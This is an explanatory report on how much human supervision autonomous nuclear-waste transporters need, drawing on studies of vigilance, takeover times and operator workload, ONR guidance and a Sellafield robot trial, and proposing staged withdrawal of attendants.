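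The guide distinguishes control from supervision. Control means keeping the work within plans and limits, partly by physical measures, so interlocks and a safety controller can do much of it. Supervision means oversight and guidance. The guide quotes a dictionary that defines "supervise" as "watch and direct", but supervision under the guide should also match the risk. An inspector might therefore accept occasional checks on a closed flask in a locked store but still want someone watching an unshielded box.

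### Guards, cameras and the radio link

Taking the driver out of a Sellafield transporter would not by itself remove the armed escort or the continuous camera watch. Nuclear Engineering International links the cameras to safeguards against the diversion of nuclear material. Someone watching for diversion mainly watches the package, while a driving supervisor mainly watches the road ahead. One person might manage both on a short, slow journey, but the site would have to test this before relying on it.

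Police officers following the vehicle would probably notice smoke or a swerve, but their job is to guard the load, so the licensee would have to train and appoint them before counting them as supervisors. If they stay close to the flask, they also receive some of the dose that the driver used to receive. A site that removes the driver from vehicles carrying its most sensitive packages may therefore still need two officers to accompany them.

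The remote link creates a new security risk. Someone who broke into it might start a vehicle, hide an alarm or show the supervisor an old picture. The site can limit the damage by restricting what the link can carry. A supervisor needs to stop the vehicle and to start journeys that staff on site have already approved, but rarely needs to steer. No remote command should be able to change the settings of the protective layer.

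Safety and security can also conflict. Stopping the vehicle when its radio link fails protects pedestrians, but it also lets anyone who can interfere with the radio halt a loaded vehicle. Letting the vehicle drive on without contact would be a poor solution. For loads that someone might want to steal, keeping the police nearby is probably better.

### Attended, remotely supervised or unattended

Adelard expects human oversight to decrease as an AI system gains autonomy. When a system gives advice, a person reviews and accepts its output. When a system has limited control, an operator can still intervene or veto an action. Oversight of a fully autonomous system is likely to be limited, and may consist of reviewing logs, looking for trends and making periodic checks.

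Adelard lists three factors that determine how much oversight a system needs: how serious a failure would be, how much autonomy the AI has, and how well its interface lets people see and question what it is doing. On a waste vehicle, the seriousness of a failure depends mostly on the load. Current AI is weak on the third factor because it cannot meaningfully explain its own decisions. A supervisor can see that the planner has chosen the left fork but may have no way to find out why. If people cannot keep adequate control, Adelard suggests reducing the system's autonomy.

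The comparison below applies those levels and factors to transport.

| | Attended | Remotely supervised | Unattended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose during the drive | One person still receives it | None to the supervisor | None |
| How soon a person can stop it | Quickly, if they are looking and can reach a button | Later, because of the link delay | Only after an alarm |
| Reliance on the radio link | Very little | Throughout the journey | For alarms and restarts |
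| Suitable authority for the AI | Any level, in a trial | Advice or limited control | None, or limited control where every error is tolerable |
| Problem most likely to go unnoticed | A fault inside the software | Anything off camera | A plausible error, such as a delivery to the wrong bay |

For nuclear uses of AI, Adelard considers it most realistic to keep a human in the loop, with a person mediating all the AI's decisions or the key ones. That person can make most of the key decisions without watching the whole drive, by approving the package and the route before departure and any restart after a long stop. Each of these decisions can wait a few minutes while the person considers it carefully.

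### Attention fades within minutes

Watching a vehicle that almost never goes wrong is difficult because there is little to do. *Underload on the Road* (McWilliams and Ward, 2021) reviews research on people monitoring partly automated cars. In studies of sustained attention going back to wartime radar operators, performance fell mainly during the first 15 minutes and then levelled off. Most of that decline could therefore happen within a 20-minute waste transfer.

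*Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), by Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton, looked for the same effect in drivers of a simulated automated car, who had to spot hazards that the automation might miss. According to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), the drivers detected 30 per cent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that in a follow-up experiment, drivers' ability to react to such hazards fell by as much as 21 per cent after 40 minutes.

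A 30 per cent fall in the share of faults a supervisor catches can nearly quadruple the share they miss. If they catch 90 per cent at the start of a shift, they would catch about 63 per cent after the fall, and the share they miss would rise from 10 to 37 per cent.

The experiments tested car drivers in simulators, and nobody seems to have repeated them with waste transporters. The problem could be milder at a site with one short journey a day, where the supervisor starts fresh each time, but it could also be worse because faults would be much rarer than in an experiment. If the vehicle made one visible mistake in 1,000 journeys, a supervisor who watched all 250 journeys a year would see one every four years on average.

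Trust also makes people less watchful. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) gave participants three simulated drives in a car that could drive itself but sometimes needed them to take over. Participants monitored the car more when the risk was high. Their trust dropped as soon as the automation failed, then recovered completely. A site therefore can't rely on one failure to keep its supervisors alert.

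In *Do you trust me?*, people rode on public roads in a car that seemed to drive itself while a hidden experimenter steered. After a couple of hours, most did not intervene when the car swerved around a sudden hazard. Their inaction is weaker evidence of over-trust than it first seems, because the car was already avoiding the hazard and grabbing the wheel might have made things worse.

Interviews suggest that some people also defeat the systems meant to keep them attentive. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes 103 interviews with users of Tesla's driver-assistance software, in which people reported that the hands-on-wheel check was easy to get around. It also cites a study of 26 professional safety drivers, who instead braked and steered in anticipation and took over early because they knew their vehicles were unpredictable. People can monitor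 a vehicle well when it often goes wrong, but it is difficult to keep them doing so once the vehicle has improved.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) found that people monitoring vehicles were more aware of the situation when vibration cues replaced or supplemented a visual display, and their workload did not increase. A vibrating wristband could alert a supervisor when the vehicle leaves its route, although a vehicle that can detect this error well enough to trigger the alert can probably stop by itself.

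### Two seconds before a collision

People who argue for a human monitor often assume that the monitor will press the stop button in time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take back control of automated cars. They measure takeover time from when the car alerts the driver to take over until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes.

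In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and their conditions often differed too much for a close comparison. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars. Some people take much longer than the average, so a design based on it would not give them enough time.

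Suppose the planner is driving towards a person two seconds away and the protective layer has failed. Part of those two seconds has to go on braking:

time left to react = 2 − v/2a

Here v is the speed and a is the deceleration, again 0.8 m/s². The last column subtracts 0.3 seconds, the time for a picture to reach the control room and a command to return. That is twice the typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds given in Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

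| Speed | Distance to the person | Time to react beside the vehicle | Time to react remotely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 0.6 m | 1.8 s | 1.5 s |
| 1.2 m/s | 2.4 m | 1.25 s | 0.95 s |
| 5 mph | 4.5 m | 0.6 s | 0.3 s |
| 10 mph | 8.9 m | None | None |

In every row, a supervisor who took the average 2.72 seconds to react would stop the vehicle too late. At walking pace, a supervisor who matched the faster real-car average would stop it just in time from beside the vehicle, but not from a control room. At 10 mph, the vehicle would hit the person in its path even if the supervisor reacted instantly.

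These figures still overstate how well the supervisor performs, because timing starts only when the car requests help. If its planning software wrongly classifies the road as clear, the car will not send a request. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. Its software determined only 1.3 seconds before the collision that emergency braking was necessary, according to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021). The backup driver at the wheel was watching television on her phone, according to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*.

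UK nuclear guidance supports the same conclusion. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) tells inspectors that protection against faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes should start automatically, and that the safety case should not need anyone to act during that time. The figure comes from reactor control rooms, where diagnosis can be hard. ONR lets the licensee of a simpler facility argue for a shorter period, but no licensee could justify one as short as two seconds.

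A licensee should therefore give the supervisor no credit for preventing a sudden collision. Slower errors leave more time to react. If a vehicle moving at walking pace takes a wrong turn 20 metres before a shield door, the supervisor has about 17 seconds, which is long enough for most people to notice and stop it. ONR does not require the 30-minute assumption in the overall estimate of risk, which uses realistic figures, so the licensee could include some credit for such cases there, backed by timed trials.

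The supervisor is most useful for problems that the protective layer is not designed to detect. They might notice that the vehicle is carrying the wrong package, that its detour leads towards an incident, or that fog is closing in. Listing these tasks in the safety case gives the supervisor a job that a person can do.

### How many vehicles can one person watch?

The answer depends heavily on what "watch" means. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues tested experienced military operators in a simulated control room. Five of them first monitored the condition of five drones using a paper checklist. Each check took five minutes, and they noticed a drone leaving its route only after about three minutes.

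The researchers then improved the display to show one warning symbol for each drone and an automatic alert for route errors. With this display, the operators could supervise 15 to 17 drones and noticed route errors in five seconds. When they also had to find the cause of each fault, they could supervise only 10.

Controlling the missions was much harder. Ten operators tried to use three drones to guard a building, follow a vehicle and scan a shoreline, and seven gave up. In a later test with better tools, one person could handle three drones but not four. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, people found three drones fairly manageable but more than six challenging.

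Porat and colleagues also tested a ground vehicle patrolling a fence at 7 km/h, which is closer to a waste transporter.

| | One person drives, another observes | One person does both |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an obstacle | 4 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Obstacles missed | 3% | 6% |
| Time to identify a hazard on the fence | 3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Fence hazards missed | 2% | 5% |

At that speed the vehicle covers almost 14 metres in seven seconds. Every missed obstacle was a hole in the ground, which a flat scanner field would miss too. A person inspecting the route before departure would probably help more here than a second person at the screen. The samples were very small (six people in one condition and three in the other), so the table gives only a rough estimate of the difference.

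Waymo needs far fewer people because its remote agents don't watch the cars. In February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer queries from the cars and give advice that the software may reject. This works only when the software detects that a car needs help, and it may not do so if it has misclassified a closed road as open.

The ratio is also a poor measure of how busy the agents are. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose how often people intervene. It also describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an agent gave the car incorrect information. Remote agents can therefore add errors as well as correct them. For safety systems, ONR's guidance sensibly recommends that operators be able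 to start a protective action but not cancel a correct one.

*Introducing ROADS* (2025) raises the question of what happens to the other vehicles while the operator deals with one. Suppose a site has five vehicles, each needs help once every ten hours of driving, and each problem takes half an hour. While the operator deals with one vehicle, there is nearly a one in five chance that another will need help. This hardly matters if every vehicle can wait safely, but if one might be in a shield doorway, the site needs a second person on call.

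Even when a supervisor has only one vehicle, different tasks can compete for their attention. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) divides control-centre work between a remote operator, who deals with driving problems, and a fleet manager. A nuclear site could do the same by having someone other than the vehicle's supervisor telephone the receiving store about the next day's delivery.

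### What a robot dog showed at Sellafield

World Nuclear News' *Remotely operated robot deployed at Sellafield* reports that in 2025 specialists operated a Spot robot at Sellafield from outside the site. They worked in an immersive room at a science park in Whitehaven and received live video. The robot was in a non-critical area, and the teams had spent the preceding months setting up the digital and cyber security arrangements.

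The trial shows that a licensee can set up a control link across the boundary of a very sensitive site and satisfy itself that the link is secure enough for this purpose. Many people might have expected security rules to prevent this. The trial also suggests that deploying even a light robot takes a lot of preparation.

Sellafield's remote operation of Spot provides almost no evidence about supervising an autonomous vehicle, because a person operated the robot throughout. Spot carried no waste package, so nobody had to arrange an escort or a safeguards watch for one. Neither World Nuclear News nor Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* gives the delay on the remote-control link or says how often it failed. Sellafield Ltd calls the operation a trial and plans to extend secure remote operation to other robots while strengthening cyber security.

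A waste vehicle's supervisor can work from a control room inside the site fence instead of off-site. This would avoid sending commands across the boundary and put the supervisor closer to a stranded vehicle.

Sellafield could collect the missing evidence about the link cheaply by fitting the same radio equipment to an ordinary van, driving it along the transfer route and recording every delay and dropout by location. If 600 trips passed without a serious dropout, the company could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one trip in 200 would have one. The radio on the real transporter would need to be in a similar position to the van's, because a steel flask beside the antenna could block the signal.

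### Withdrawing people in stages

A site can withdraw people gradually, starting with silent running while a driver is still in control. This order has some support. Adelard suggests that an AI system could first act only on request and gain more autonomy later, and the regulators' first sandbox exercise proposed a similar sequence. No source gives pass marks for a waste vehicle, so the numbers below are illustrative.

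| Stage | Rule | Criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Enter when | The planner's software is locked and someone has inspected the route on foot | Locking: ONR and the Environment Agency; inspection: illustrative |
| | Stop if | The test equipment affects the driver's controls | Illustrative |
| | Go back to simulation if | A change to the planner could invalidate earlier tests | ONR's proportionate revalidation; the step back is illustrative |
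| Attended | Enter when | The planner has made no dangerous decision in 300 silent journeys, and the vehicle stops in time with its heaviest load | Stopping test: ISO's truck standard; number: illustrative |
| | Stop if | The vehicle leaves its route or the protective layer fails | Illustrative |
| | Go back to silent running if | The planner gives two dangerous commands within 100 journeys | Illustrative |
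| Remotely supervised | Enter when | Fast faults trigger automatic protection, and the attendant has caught nothing that the equipment missed in 250 journeys | Automatic protection: ONR; number: illustrative |
| | Stop if | The radio link or the camera watch fails | Link: National Nuclear Laboratory; stopping for lost cameras: illustrative |
| | Go back to attended if | The supervisor misses three planted faults in ten | Illustrative |
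| Unattended | Enter when | An appointed person is on call, and the supervisor has made no useful catch in a further 250 journeys | Appointed person: ONR; number: illustrative |
| | Stop if | Nobody answers an alarm within two minutes | Illustrative |
| | Go back to remote supervision if | A review of the logs finds an error that a supervisor could have seen | Log reviews: Adelard; the step back is illustrative |

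The most important criterion is the number of times the supervisor noticed a real problem that the equipment had missed. If this happened several times last year, the site is not ready to withdraw the supervisor. If it never happened in 250 journeys, the site can be 95 per cent confident that it would happen on fewer than 1.2 per cent of journeys.

That result also depends on how attentive the supervisor was. If they noticed only 70 per cent of the problems, the limit on the underlying rate rises to 1.7 per cent, or about four problems a year. That rate might be acceptable for a closed flask that can safely stand on the road, but it would be far too high for an unshielded box, which may need a supervisor permanently.

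Trainers could test the supervisor directly by planting faults, such as a wrong route or a package in the wrong bay, during a run with a dummy load and recording whether the supervisor notices. The supervisor could meet the standard for weld inspection, a 90 per cent detection rate, by finding 29 such faults in a row. A supervisor who detects 90 per cent of faults would miss three or more out of ten only about 7 per cent of the time, so missing that many is a reasonable trigger for going back. People who know a test is coming will probably do better than usual, so the trainers should spread the faults over many ordinary days.

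At one journey a day, each of the last two steps would take about a year. The site could complete the silent journeys faster by putting the sensors on other vehicles. An AGV on a fixed route has no planner to compare with a driver, so it could start at the attended stage. Each approval should apply only to the loads and routes in the trial. For example, a vehicle might be approved to run unattended with empty flasks but still need a supervisor when it carries full ones.

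The site should keep enough staff and equipment to return to the previous stage within, say, a week. If it has retrained its attendants for other jobs and sold the old transporter, managers will be under pressure to explain away a bad result.

### Should a person stay in the routine decisions?

The operator's experience is a good argument for keeping a person involved. Adelard notes that the first sign of trouble is often just a concern that something may be wrong, and that noticing it depends greatly on experience. Nobody can write a complete list of such signs for the vehicle's software. For example, a supervisor who has driven the route for ten years may know that a particular door always sticks after heavy rain.

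However, people gradually lose that experience once they are withdrawn. Adelard says operators should be able to do the task by hand or with conventional tools. Suppose five drivers used to make 50 transfers each a year, 250 in total. If only five a year still need manual driving, each driver gets one, probably in a difficult situation. Driving one transfer in ten by hand would give each driver five a year. At the earlier figure of 0.02 mSv for each of two workers, the collective dose would be 1 person-mSv a year. Practising with an empty flask would involve no dose and is almost certainly better.

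The argument against routine human approval is that it can become automatic. A person who has approved 500 correct routes may not look closely at the next one. According to Adelard, people may also rely too much on AI because they overestimate what it can do or doubt their own ability. The supervisor then rarely checks the route, and the site's safety case may look stronger than it is. The approval would be more useful if the supervisor selected the destination before seeing the planner's choice. The computer could then prevent the vehicle from starting if the two choices differed.

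Legal responsibility is only a limited reason for keeping someone at the screen, because the licensee cannot pass its duties to a supervisor, a software supplier or a contractor's control centre. If a contractor breaches a licence condition, the licensee is also guilty of an offence. EU machinery rules also allow supervision that is not continuous.

Naming a supervisor could make responsibility less clear. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* argues that who was responsible for what becomes unclear after an accident, and that operators intervene late partly because they cannot understand the system's decisions. It would be unfair to blame a supervisor for a collision that no one could have stopped in two seconds. The licensee should write down which problems the supervisor is expected to notice, how long they have to respond, and which failures the equipment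 must prevent.
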